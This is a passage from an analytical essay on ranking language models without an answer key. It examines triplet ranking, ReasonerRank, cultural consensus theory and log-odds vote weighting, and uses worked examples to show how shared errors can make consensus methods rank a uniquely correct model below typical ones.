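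In the original five-model pool, every judge prefers the more accurate contestant, so model 1 wins all four of its contests, model 2 wins three, and so on. The new reputations are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A second round gives the same numbers and the algorithm stops. Model 5's reputation is now zero, so its votes no longer count.

The full algorithm still ranks the models correctly with the two copies in the pool. When model 1 is compared with one of the copies, the other copy votes for that copy, but models 2 and 3 both vote for model 1. Under average agreement, the gap between two scores, S_i − S_j, depends on the size of every difference A_ik − A_jk, so one near copy can outweigh several judges. The first round of Full Triplet Ranking counts only how many of these differences are positive. A family of identical models can beat a better outsider only if it makes up more than half the pool.

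Counting votes also has a drawback. If errors are independent and evenly spread, a judge votes for the more accurate contestant when it does better than guessing and against it when it does worse. In the first round, a majority of the judges must therefore do better than guessing, whereas average agreement only needs their competences to add up to more than zero. Later rounds of the full algorithm give more weight to the models that won the first, so they can reinforce a wrong result as easily as a right one.

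The reputations don't seem to measure how far apart the models are in performance, although Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest they might. If the accuracies in the example were 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86, and there were enough questions for every judge to vote correctly, the reputations would still be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Xu and colleagues object that the reputations are a heuristic with no probabilistic interpretation, so they can't be used to test whether a difference in rank is statistically meaningful. There is also no proof that the loop stops. Each reputation is a multiple of 1/(n − 1), so the loop has finitely many possible states and must either settle or repeat a cycle. A cap on the number of rounds would stop the loop if it cycles.

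A greedy pass through n models evaluates n − 2 triplets and removes two models. The total over all passes is (n − 2) + (n − 4) + …, which is about n²/4, or O(n²). The full algorithm evaluates all n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triplets, which is O(n³). For 40 models, the greedy algorithm evaluates 380 triplets and the full algorithm evaluates 9,880.

The gap matters if a judge has to read two outputs and choose between them, but it hardly matters with a symmetric measure, because the ranker can compute the 780 pairwise agreement rates once and use them for every verdict in both algorithms. Dhurandhar and colleagues also sketch a faster variant, in which the two models left after the first greedy pass rank all the others, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to n.

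### When the triplet rule is certain to work

The paper's Lemma 1 concerns three models with accuracies a_i > a_j > a_k. No two of them ever give the same wrong answer. If

a_k < a_i + a_j − 1,

then models i and j both reject model k.

To prove this, let e_i = 1 − a_i be the share of questions that model i gets wrong, and define e_j and e_k the same way. The condition becomes e_k > e_i + e_j, meaning that the worst model makes more errors than the other two combined. Models i and j can disagree only on questions that at least one of them gets wrong, so they disagree on at most a share e_i + e_j of the questions. Because no wrong answers coincide, model k disagrees with both of them on every question it gets wrong, which is a share e_k. So if e_k > e_i + e_j, models i and j agree with each other more than either agrees with k.

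Theorem 1 allows shared errors up to a limit m and requires

a_k < a_i + a_j − 1 − m.

The argument is the same, except that model k may now give the same wrong answer as model i or j on some questions. It still disagrees with each of those models on at least a share e_k − m of the questions, and this is greater than e_i + e_j by the condition.

The theorem defines m as a fraction of the incorrect responses, but the proof adds m directly to an accuracy, which only makes sense if m is a fraction of all questions. The theorem is true on either reading, but its condition is stricter than necessary under the stated definition. For example, if model k is right 60% of the time and shares half of its wrong answers with another model, the overlap is 20% of all questions, well below the 50% that the proof would allow for.

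Here are some accuracies to try the condition on.

| a_i | a_j | a_k | Limit on a_k, m = 0 | Limit on a_k, m = 0.1 | Certain to drop k? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes, in both cases |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Only if m = 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.1 | −0.2 | No |

When two of the three models are very good, the rule needs no assumption about m. Model k can share an error with model j only where j is wrong, so they share errors on at most a fraction e_j of the questions. The rule therefore always drops k if e_k > e_i + 2e_j. If the two good models have accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90, the rule is certain to drop any third model with accuracy below 0.75, however many errors it shares with the others.

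The condition is much harder to meet for a whole pool, because it must hold for every triplet. If the models are ordered from most to least accurate, each error rate from the third on must exceed the sum of the previous two, so error rates must grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers. Suppose the best model gets 20% of the questions wrong. Even if the models shared no errors, the third would need an error rate above 40%, the fourth above 60% and the fifth above 100%, which is impossible, so the pool could contain at most four models.

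The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper's example has three models with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% on five prompts, and the rule correctly drops the third, although 0.4 is not less than 0.8 + 0.6 − 1. The condition covers the worst case, in which models i and j never make an error on the same question and model k is right only where its judges are also right. If errors are instead independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the expected agreement rate is highest for the two best models whenever both do better than guessing, with no minimum gap in accuracy. For the last row of the table, with four options per question, the rates are 0.300 for the two best models, 0.283 for the best and the worst, and 0.270 for the other pair. The rule works there in expectation, but detecting differences that small takes many questions.

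No condition on the three accuracies alone can be necessary for the worst model to lose, because for any accuracies there is some pattern of answers in which it does.

### The order of the two best models

If the condition of Theorem 1 holds for every triplet in the pool, the paper's Proposition 1 guarantees that the greedy algorithm returns the correct ranking, except for the order of the two best models. Every triplet drops its worst model, so the two best always remain after the first pass, and either can then judge the rest correctly. No better model is left to judge those two, so the algorithm orders them at random. Even under ideal conditions, it therefore identifies the capability leader, the model with the highest true accuracy, half the time.

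Dhurandhar and colleagues mention in a footnote that the last triplet comparison could decide the order instead, with the third model in that triplet judging which of the two remaining models is better. The full algorithm similarly has the other n − 2 models, all weaker than the two best, vote on which of those two ranks first.

A weak judge can still pick the better of two models if there are enough questions. In the five-model pool, model 3 agrees with model 1 on 64% of questions and with model 2 on 58%, so its vote should go to model 1, the better model. Separating models 1 and 2 by two standard errors takes about 230 questions with model 3 as the judge, about 640 with model 5, and about 100 with an answer key.

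More questions help only because the errors in this pool are independent. A judge's vote between two models depends only on the questions they answer differently. Suppose model 1 is better than model 2 because it gets more hard questions right, but the judges give the same wrong answers as model 2 on those questions. The judges then vote for model 2, and adding similar questions makes the wrong result more certain. Two models that share enough errors will outvote a third model even if it answers every question correctly.

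### Tests on summaries

The main experiments used outputs that HELM had collected from 40 models on two sets of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM. The models are old by now and include OpenAI's original GPT-3 models, BLOOM, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. Dhurandhar and colleagues ranked random pools of 5 to 15 models, never all 40 at once, and ran ten trials for each pool size. They compared both triplet algorithms with a ranking by the most common answer. With 3,000 prompts, the average scores were as follows.

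| Method | CNN/DM, RBO | CNN/DM, MAP-5 | XSUM, RBO | XSUM, MAP-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Triplet Ranking | 0.889 | 0.782 | 0.879 | 0.761 |
| Greedy Triplet Ranking | 0.885 | 0.746 | 0.871 | 0.731 |
| Most common answer | 0.805 | 0.460 | 0.788 | 0.371 |

The standard deviations were 0.05 to 0.08 for RBO and 0.26 to 0.34 for MAP-5, so the two triplet algorithms are practically equal, and both are well ahead of the most common answer. More prompts helped at first. On CNN/DM, the full algorithm's MAP-5 rose from 0.677 with 100 prompts to 0.815 with 1,000, then fell slightly. The last increase probably didn't help because the 3,000 prompts are 1,000 articles in three variations each.

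The ranking treated as true here also comes from ROUGE. Dhurandhar and colleagues had no human ratings, so they ranked the models by how many word pairs their summaries shared with a reference summary. The triplet judges used the same measure to compare the models with one another. The experiment therefore tests whether a model whose wording resembles the other models' also resembles the reference, which could happen even if the models don't differ in quality. For instance, if most models write summaries about as long as the reference, a model that writes much longer ones scores lower in both comparisons.

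An RBO of 0.8 or 0.9 is also easy to overrate. With p = 0.95, the first ten depths carry only 40% of the total weight (1 − 0.95^10). The usual method for lists that end there carries the overlap at the last depth forward. Two complete rankings of the same ten models always overlap fully at depth ten, so the other 60% of the weight counts as perfect agreement. Calculated this way, random orders average 0.90 for five models, 0.80 for ten and 0.72 for fifteen. MAP-5 has a similar problem in small pools, since any order of five models scores 1. Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the rankings got worse as pools grew, but at least part of that drop would occur with random rankings too.

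A smaller test on CNN/DM, with ten models at a time, shows how much this matters. It also ranked the models using Prometheus-2, a language model trained to grade other models' outputs. For every pair of models, Prometheus-2 was asked "Which is the better response?" on 50 prompts, and models were ranked by the share of comparisons they won. The last row of the table, calculated for random orders, is not from the paper.

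| Method | RBO | MAP-3 | MAP-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Triplet Ranking | 0.835 | 0.200 | 0.523 |
| Greedy Triplet Ranking | 0.841 | 0.300 | 0.448 |
| Prometheus-2 | 0.806 | 0.200 | 0.354 |
| Most common answer | 0.792 | 0.144 | 0.296 |
| Random order | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

On MAP-3, the full algorithm only tied with the judge model at 0.200, although the paper concludes that its methods beat the judge on every measure. A random shuffle would also score 0.200. The greedy algorithm scored 0.300, but with a standard deviation of 0.26, so it is not clearly better than chance. Both triplet algorithms seem to do better than chance on the top five, but the results give little reason to trust either one's top three. Ranking by the most common answer scored near the random level on all three measures, which suggests that its RBO of about 0.8 in the main experiments is also weak evidence that it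 ranks models well.

The comparison is also a bit unfair to Prometheus-2. It had to choose the better summary, and its choice counted as right if that summary shared more word pairs with the reference than the other did. But Dhurandhar and colleagues found that its ratings of coherence, fluency and similar qualities agreed poorly with human annotators' ratings, so it may simply have been a weak judge. They did not check whether it favoured the response it saw first.

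The results depended heavily on how widely the models in the pool ranged in ability. When the models were evenly spaced in the true order, the full algorithm did very well. When they all came from the same part of the order, the three methods performed about equally, and worse. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the order of nearly equal models hardly matters. But that depends on the purpose, since anyone choosing among the leading models is comparing close competitors.

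### Simulated multiple choice

For multiple choice, Dhurandhar and colleagues generated the answers artificially, with model accuracies between 10% and 90% and between 2 and 50 possible answers per question. Ranking by the most common answer did about as well as the full algorithm. When the best model had an accuracy of 90%, the RBO was 0.981 for the full algorithm, 0.980 for the most common answer and 0.919 for the greedy algorithm. When the best model's accuracy was only 30%, the scores fell to 0.694, 0.668 and 0.622. The greedy algorithm was always clearly behind, unlike on summaries. Voting is easy when answers are single letters, and the researchers say that the most common answer is possibly the better choice there.

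The simulated data lack the main difficulty of real data, which is that models' errors are correlated. The generator uses only the models' accuracies, the number of possible answers and the number of questions, so nothing makes particular models share errors or some questions harder than others. In the appendix's sample of five questions with ten options each, five models give seven wrong answers, and no two models give the same wrong answer to a question. If wrong answers are random, two models that both miss a question with 50 options give the same answer about 2% of the time. On HELM's real multiple-choice questions, which mostly have far fewer options, the figure was 60%. The simulation shows how well the methods handle random variation, but it provides little evidence about how they perform on real models with correlated errors.

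All three methods failed when there were very few possible answers. The paper attributes this to coinciding wrong answers, which are unavoidable on yes/no questions, but the choice of accuracies probably made the failure worse. The best of the paper's 25 simulated models has an accuracy of 50%, so on yes/no questions none of them beats chance and most do worse. Those that do worse have negative competence, so as judges they vote for the less accurate contestant, and the recovered order tends toward the reverse of the true one. With ten options, nearly all the same accuracies would be above chance, and this problem would disappear. Real models seldom do much worse than chance on yes/no questions, so the methods might work better there than the simulation suggests, provided the models don't share too many errors.

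In the simulations that reversed comparisons at random, both triplet algorithms held up much better than consensus scoring at low and medium levels of noise, and the full algorithm did best. This is probably because consensus scoring compares each model with a single reference per question, the most common answer, while the full algorithm uses many judges, whose random mistakes partly cancel out. This matters for free text, where matching is never exact, although real matching mistakes are less random than the simulated ones.

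Zhang and colleagues later reported that ReasonerRank, their system for scoring models' reasoning, outperformed both triplet ranking and majority voting.

### Four chatbots and three annotators

The only test against human preferences was small. It compared a chatbot with three variants that a team at IBM had fine-tuned, each toward a different moral objective. The four models answered 100 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a dataset of chatbot conversations with notes on the moral values in them. Three annotators picked the best of the four responses to each prompt.

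The annotators' choices ranked variant 1 first, then variant 2, variant 3 and the original model. Full Triplet Ranking returned the same order with variants 2 and 3 swapped, and Dhurandhar and colleagues had heard that those two were close. A random order of four models gets both the first and the last place right one time in twelve. The original model may also have been easy to place last, since the three fine-tuned variants had all gone through the same kind of training and it had not. Its answers could have differed from theirs for that reason alone, and the triplet rule would then have put it last whether or not it was worse.

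## Giving more weight to models that seem competent

When a pool of models votes on the answers, stronger models should probably count for more. Full Triplet Ranking already does something like this with its reputations, but the size of its weights is rather arbitrary. For yes/no questions, there is an exact rule for setting the weights if the models' errors are independent and the ranker knows each model's accuracy.

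Suppose one model with an accuracy of 0.95 answers yes, and three models with accuracies of 0.60 answer no. If yes is correct, the probability of these four answers is 0.95 × 0.4³ = 0.061. If no is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.6³ = 0.011. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, there is an 85% chance that the first model is right.

Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a weighted vote. Each model gets the weight ln(a_i/(1 − a_i)), the log-odds of its accuracy, and the answer with the larger total wins. Model 1 has a weight of 2.94, while the other three have 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. Outvoting model 1 would take eight models like the other three. A model that guesses gets a weight of zero, and one that does worse than guessing gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer.

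In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) derive this rule and note that a competent minority can easily outweigh a majority when the group is small and its members differ in competence. In large groups, the weighted vote usually gives the same answers as a simple majority.

With K options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight becomes ln[(K − 1)a_i/(1 − a_i)]. For K = 4, model 1 has a weight of 4.04 and the other three have a total of 4.51, so the three now win if they all choose the same option. Their agreement is stronger evidence than it was on a yes/no question because three models that err at random would rarely choose the same wrong answer. But if the models that err all choose the same wrong option, there are effectively only two answers, and the single model should win again.

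The rule works only as well as the accuracy estimates it uses. If the ranker estimates model 1's accuracy at 0.75 on a yes/no question, model 1's weight drops to 1.10 and the other three models outvote it.

### Estimating competence from agreement

Anthropologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A researcher who asks local people which diseases are contagious doesn't know which answers their culture considers right, or which people know those answers best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a method, now called the cultural consensus model, for estimating both from the answers alone.

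The model assumes that each question has one correct answer for everybody. Like the result for average agreement, it also assumes independent errors, evenly spread guesses and equally hard questions. The competence D_i is now the probability that person i knows the answer without guessing, so it can't be negative.

As in the formula for average agreement, the agreement rate A_ij depends only on K and the product of the two competences. Correcting it for guessing leaves just the product:

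M_ij = (K A_ij − 1)/(K − 1) = D_i D_j.

Two people give one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. Three people give three equations. Multiplying M_12 by M_13 gives D_1² D_2 D_3, and dividing by M_23 removes the last two factors, so

D_1 = √(M_12 M_13 / M_23).

Respondent 1 therefore scores high by agreeing with the other two more than they agree with each other.

Romney and colleagues tested the model on 41 students, who answered 40 true/false general-knowledge questions. Students 2 and 5 gave the same answer to 27 of the questions, students 2 and 9 to 25, and students 5 and 9 to 34. With K = 2, the corrected agreement is 2A_ij − 1, or 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. The competence of student 2 is then √(0.35 × 0.25/0.70) = 0.35, the same as the figure calculated from the answer key.

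That was partly luck. The same calculation gives 0.99 for student 5 and 0.71 for student 9, although both have a competence of 0.80 according to the key. Replacing student 9 in the formula with student 29, who is much weaker, lowers the estimate for student 5 to 0.42. Students 5 and 29 agreed on only 21 questions, one more than expected by chance, and one more match would have doubled their corrected agreement from 0.05 to 0.10.

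With more than three people, there are more equations than unknowns, and sampling noise keeps the equations from all holding at once. Romney and colleagues therefore used a least-squares method from factor analysis to find the competences that came closest to satisfying them all. The estimates improved as they added students.

| Student | Three students | Four students | All 41 students | Answer key |
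|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 29 | – | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Across all 41 students, the correlation between the estimates and the competences from the answer key was 0.93. It was 0.98 for a psychology exam with 60 students and 0.89 for another with 35. A vote weighted by the estimates recovered 39 of the 40 quiz answers. The exception was a false statement, believed by most of the students, that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

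Even the four students in the table were enough to recover 37 answers, although student 5 had too much influence. With an estimated competence of about 0.9, that student's vote carried almost the same weight as the other three combined. Using the competence calculated from the answer key would have reduced the weight from 3.06 to 2.20. Log-odds weights grow fastest at high competence, so small errors in estimating competence matter most for the best members of a pool.

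If the assumptions hold, competence can be estimated almost as well without a key as with one. In simulations with ten respondents and 50 questions, Batchelder and Romney got average estimates within 0.02 of the true competences. The estimates varied from run to run only slightly more than estimates made with the key would have.

The equal-difficulty assumption seems to be the least troublesome. Romney and colleagues report that even fairly large violations made little difference in their simulations. Batchelder and Romney also outlined a version of the model in which some questions are easier than others, and *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014) describes question difficulty and guessing biases as regular features of such models. Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012) developed a maximum-likelihood estimation method.

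Shared errors are much more damaging. Suppose three models answer yes/no questions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. If their errors are independent, M_12 and M_13 are 0.32, M_23 is 0.16, and the formula correctly gives model 1 a competence of 0.8. If models 2 and 3 instead make most of their errors together, so that they agree on 90% of questions, M_23 rises to 0.80. This lowers the estimate for model 1 to 0.36 and raises the other two from 0.40 to 0.89, which correspond to accuracies of 68% for the best model and 95% for the others. Weighting the votes by these estimates would be worse than leaving them unweighted.

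Romney and colleagues write that the method "lacks robustness" when respondents "know" incorrect answers, and they suggest a factor analysis as a check. If one competence per person explains the agreement, the analysis should find one dominant factor, positive for everyone and several times larger than the next. The largest factor explained 69% of the variance and the next 8% in data from Guatemala on which diseases are contagious. The figures were 23% and 20% for whether diseases need hot or cold medicines, and they concluded that the respondents had no common set of beliefs to measure.

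For language models, the check might reveal a family with its own shared errors. It would not reveal an error that the whole pool makes; the *Spartacus* quiz passed the check easily.

### ReasonerRank chooses its voters by how they reason

A ranker could look for signs of competence in the outputs instead of inferring it from agreement. ReasonerRank asks each model for an answer, three steps of reasoning, supporting evidence and a one-sentence conclusion. It then ranks the pool as follows.

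1. Check the format. Each missing part costs a model one point.
2. Measure how similar each reasoning step is to the next with an embedding model, and average the results.
3. Match each step with the most similar piece of evidence, and average those similarities too.
4. Add up the scores and select the highest-scoring models, called the top group here.
5. For each question, take the most common answer in the top group as the consensus answer.
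6. Rank all the models by how often they give that answer.

Only models in the top group vote, each with full weight. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, on seven logic and error-detection tasks from the BBH benchmark, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ranked 14 models on MMLU and BBH, with a top group of six for each, and ten models on GSM8K, with a top group of four. The models ranged from Google's small Gemma-2B to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In the table below, top-3 overlap is set precision for k = 3, and the rows for random order are calculated, not taken from the paper.

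| Benchmark | Method | RBO | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | ReasonerRank | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| | Most common answer | 0.797 | 0.608 |
| | Full Triplet Ranking | 0.782 | 0.526 |
| | Greedy Triplet Ranking | 0.766 | 0.474 |
| | Random order | 0.536 | 0.214 |
| BBH | ReasonerRank | 0.767 | 0.571 |
| | Most common answer | 0.721 | 0.524 |
| | Full Triplet Ranking | 0.531 | 0.286 |
| | Greedy Triplet Ranking | 0.585 | 0.476 |
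| | Random order | 0.536 | 0.214 |
| GSM8K | ReasonerRank | 0.831 | 1.000 |
| | Most common answer | 0.515 | 0.333 |
| | Full Triplet Ranking | 0.608 | 0.333 |
| | Greedy Triplet Ranking | 0.558 | 0.333 |
| | Random order | 0.550 | 0.300 |

ReasonerRank comes first on all three, with by far its largest lead on GSM8K. But GSM8K has no subjects to average over, so its figures apparently come from a single ranking of ten models, and finding the top three once is not strong evidence. The MMLU figures are averages over all its subjects, and ReasonerRank's lead there over the most common answer is modest.

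ReasonerRank's lead on MMLU also depends on the pool. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of models from 10 to 16, the most common answer did better than ReasonerRank with 11 models (an RBO of 0.817 against 0.785) and with 12 (0.797 against 0.773). Full Triplet Ranking also beat ReasonerRank at both sizes. Zhang and colleagues still describe ReasonerRank as consistently the best. On BBH, it had the highest RBO at every pool size, though pools drawn from the same 16 models overlap too much to count as separate tests.

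Full Triplet Ranking did no better than a random order on BBH. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the wide gaps between strong and weak models. That is surprising, because Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the algorithm worked best when models were far apart. The cause may be that some of the weak models failed on BBH entirely, and the first round of Full Triplet Ranking gives a judge that is only guessing the same weight as any other.

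In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues also claim an advantage over peer-review methods, in which models mark one another's answers. They discuss one such method, *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which gives each reviewing model a weight and adjusts the weights to match the scores that the reviewers themselves receive. But Zhang and colleagues report no scores for PiCO, so there is no comparison to assess.

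### Similar steps are not the same as sound steps

The similarity of consecutive steps is a doubtful measure of good reasoning. Suppose one model reasons that a box holds 12 eggs, so five boxes hold 60, and 50 are left after ten are used at breakfast. Another model says the five boxes hold 70 and ends up with 60 eggs. The two chains differ only in a couple of numbers, so an embedding model would score them almost alike. A model that wrote the same sentence three times would get a perfect score, and a proof that introduced a new idea halfway through would lose points. A model would also get a perfect score for its evidence section by copying each step into it.

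The format check probably has more influence than it should. A response loses a whole point for a missing part, while the similarity scores of two complete responses will usually differ by much less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look at models that reason well but ignore the required format.

Zhang and colleagues' own results cast doubt on these measures. They also ranked the models by the combined score from the early steps, without the vote. For pools of 10 to 16 models, the RBO was between 0.455 and 0.488, below the average of 0.531 to 0.55 for random orders. The top-3 overlap was at or slightly above chance. On these figures, the initial ranking hardly separates stronger from weaker models, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as doing so.

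The vote must then account for nearly all of the effect, and how much the selection adds depends on the size of the top group. These are the results for 16 models on MMLU.

| Size of top group | RBO | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.711 | 0.181 |
| 6 | 0.818 | 0.567 |
| 7 | 0.823 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 0.764 | 0.497 |
| 16 (everyone votes) | 0.803 | 0.561 |

With a group of four, the method finds the true top three no more often than chance. Only four of the 15 smaller group sizes give a higher RBO than a vote by the whole pool. Zhang and colleagues take the table as a sign of robustness, but someone without an answer key could not know that seven is a good group size and four is a bad one.

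### How early weights lock in a wrong ranking

An iterative version starts with an equal-weight vote, estimates each model's accuracy from how often it matches the consensus, converts those estimates into log-odds weights, and votes again. This tends to improve the consensus if the first one is mostly right, but can make it worse if several models share errors.

In this example, five models answer 100 yes/no questions. Models 2, 3 and 4 all miss the same 20 questions, and models 3 and 4 both miss five others. Only one model misses each of the remaining questions that are answered wrongly: models 1 and 2 miss five each, models 3 and 4 miss two each, and model 5 misses 15. Model 1 is the most capable.

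| | True accuracy | Matches consensus, round 1 | New weight | Matches consensus, round 2 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Model 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Model 3 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 2.59 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Model 4 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 2.59 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Model 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Consensus | | 0.80 correct | | 0.75 correct | |

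In round 1, models 2, 3 and 4 win the vote on the 20 questions where they share an error. Models 1 and 5 answered those questions correctly, so the consensus marks 20 correct answers wrong for each of them. In round 2, models 3 and 4 have enough combined weight (5.17 against 4.66) to win the vote on their other five shared errors too, although the other three models all answered correctly. The leader loses five more points. Round 3 produces the same consensus as round 2, so the loop stops, with the two least accurate models tied for first place and the best model fourth.

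If models 1 and 5 instead start with two votes each and the others with one, models 1 and 5 win the 20 questions by four votes to three, and the consensus is right on all 100. Each model's rate of agreement with the consensus then equals its true accuracy, and the log-odds weights from those accuracies reproduce the same consensus. This ranking is as stable as the wrong one and comes from the same outputs.

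In this example, running the loop from several starting points and keeping the solution that fits the data best would select the wrong solution, and a more thorough search would only make that more certain. If errors are assumed to be independent, the log-likelihood of the answers is about −181 under the wrong solution and −235 under the right one. The wrong solution fits far better because it counts the shared errors as correct answers from three good models, whereas under the right solution they would have to be a long series of coincidences.

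The three-respondent formula, however, estimates model 1's competence at 0.38 when the other two respondents are models 3 and 4, and at 1.10 when they are models 2 and 5. Competence cannot exceed 1, and 100 questions are too few to rule out noise in a single estimate, but a gap this large suggests that the models' errors are not independent. The formula doesn't show which group is right. Without a model like model 5 that agrees with it, the leader would be much harder to distinguish from a weak model whose errors the others don't share.

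Batchelder and Romney found something similar in real data. They divided 40 of the quiz students into ten groups of four and estimated the answer key for each group with two different methods. In seven groups the two keys were identical. In another, they differed on nine of the 40 questions because one method had arrived at quite different competences for the four students. That group was one of only two that failed the check for a single dominant factor.

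Batchelder and Romney also prove that the general form of their model fits exactly as well if every answer in the key is reversed and the good and bad respondents swap places. They suggest choosing the key under which most respondents do better than chance. That is sensible for a general-knowledge quiz, but it picks the wrong key when the questions are hard enough to mislead most of the pool.

Full Triplet Ranking's reputation updates carry the same risk, as do methods that weight models by how well they seem to grade one another's work. Ning and colleagues remove the lowest-scoring reviewers one at a time until 60% of the models are gone, so a good reviewer that disagreed with the rest early on may have no chance to recover. Xu and colleagues warn that their measure of a judge's reliability is relative to the ranking their method has learned and doesn't measure objective correctness.

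Zhang and colleagues make much the same criticism of triplets, in which two models with a shared bias can always outvote the third. They call this a "Triplet Kangaroo Court". The reputations then amplify the early mistakes. ReasonerRank avoids the amplification because it selects its voters once, holds one vote and never updates any weights, but a shared error can still win that vote. If four of the six models in a top group make the same error, their answer becomes the consensus, and a member that answered correctly loses credit. In the five-model example, a top group of three would get the 20 questions wrong if it contained two or more of models 2, 3 and 4, as seven of the ten possible groups do.

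## Why typical models gain and a uniquely right model loses

When several models share an error, a model that answered correctly loses credit under any of these methods. For the consensus score, a short formula gives the exact size of that loss, with a second term for the credit that models gain by repeating the error.

### Accuracy with two corrections

Suppose the ranker picks one consensus answer to each question, by any method. Each of a model's answers then belongs to one of five types.

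| Model i | Consensus | Counts towards accuracy | Counts towards consensus score | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Yes | |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | No | u_i |
| Wrong, same answer | Wrong | No | Yes | w_i |
| Wrong, different answer | Wrong | No | No | |
| Wrong | Right | No | No | |

The two scores differ only on the questions where model i is right against the consensus, a share u_i, and on those where it repeats the consensus error, a share w_i. So

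C_i = a_i − u_i + w_i.

This follows from counting alone, so it requires no assumption about independent errors, equal difficulty or the number of options. It holds whether the consensus comes from the whole pool, a weighted vote or a selected top group, and also when the reference is a single model. Kim and colleagues tested the single-model case and found that weaker models scored too high and stronger ones too low.

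Average agreement has the same two corrections. When each of the other models serves as the reference in turn, S_i equals the accuracy a_i, minus the average of the u terms, plus the average of the w terms. A model that is uniquely right on a question loses credit for it in every comparison.

Take a model i that is more accurate than model j. It ranks below model j exactly when

(a_i − u_i) − (a_j − u_j) < w_j − w_i.

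Here a_i − u_i is the share of questions on which model i and the consensus are both right. The better model therefore falls behind if the worse one repeats more consensus errors and that difference is larger than the better model's lead on questions the consensus gets right. The better model's correct answers to questions the consensus gets wrong don't count in the comparison.

Suppose the consensus is right on 80 of 100 questions. One model is perfect. The other is typical, meaning that its answers, right and wrong, resemble those of most of the pool. It matches 76 of the 80 correct consensus answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. On the other two questions the consensus gets wrong, it gives different wrong answers.

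| | a_i | u_i | w_i | C_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Typical model | 0.76 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.94 |

The perfect model cannot score above 0.80, because its score equals the accuracy of the consensus. The typical model would have outscored it by repeating just five of the 20 consensus errors. Even a much weaker model, right on only 61 of the 80 questions the consensus gets right and on none of the others, would score 0.81 if it repeated all 20 errors.

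In this example, any model that scores above 0.80 must have repeated some of the consensus's errors. Someone ranking models without an answer key can't use this check, because they don't know how accurate the consensus is.

### The same problem with medical tests and satellite maps

Researchers in other fields have long had to measure accuracy against a reference that contains errors. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) discusses this problem in medicine and remote sensing, where the reference labels often come from experts who disagree. Its simulations show that apparent accuracy can be well above or well below true accuracy, depending on the errors in the reference. A classifier no better than a coin toss could get a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, a common measure of how well predictions match a reference.

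Bad accuracy estimates can still rank models correctly, for example if every model's estimate is too low by the same amount. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated pairs of diagnostic tests compared against an imperfect reference, and found that the bias in the estimated difference between two tests could be fairly small. The bias was strong only when one test's errors closely followed those of the reference and the other test's errors did not. This is roughly the situation of a typical model and a capability leader when the consensus is the reference.

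The bias was larger when the comparison used odds ratios, and it then appeared even when errors were uncorrelated. This matters for votes that weight each model by its log-odds. Suppose two models answer yes/no questions with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.80, and their errors are independent of those of a consensus with an accuracy of 0.90. Their consensus scores are 0.86 and 0.74, so the difference shrinks only from 0.15 to 0.12. But the ratio of their odds of being right drops from 4.75 to 2.16. Weights based on these scores will give the better model much less of an advantage than its accuracy warrants, even with no shared errors beyond chance.

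### A perfect model against two that share errors

The triplet rule and the three-respondent formula can fail in the same way. In a second invented example, three models answer 100 open-ended questions. Model L gets all of them right, M1 gets 72 right, and M2 gets 70 right. M1 and M2 are both right on 68 questions and both wrong on 26. M1 is right and M2 wrong on four, and M2 is right and M1 wrong on two. On 25 of the 26 questions they both miss, M1 and M2 give the same wrong answer.

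Two models can easily give the same wrong answer to an open-ended question if it has a natural trap. For example, suppose a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h, since it spends twice as long on the slow leg. There are infinitely many wrong answers, but most people who get it wrong would probably say 45.

M1 and M2 agree on 68 + 25 = 93 questions. L agrees with M1 on 72 and with M2 on 70. M1 and M2 are the closest pair, so the triplet rule drops L, the perfect model.

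The three-respondent formula does no better. With unlimited possible answers, there is no chance agreement to correct for and competence is the same as accuracy, so the estimates are

- L: √(0.72 × 0.70/0.93) = 0.74
- M1: √(0.72 × 0.93/0.70) = 0.98
- M2: √(0.70 × 0.93/0.72) = 0.95

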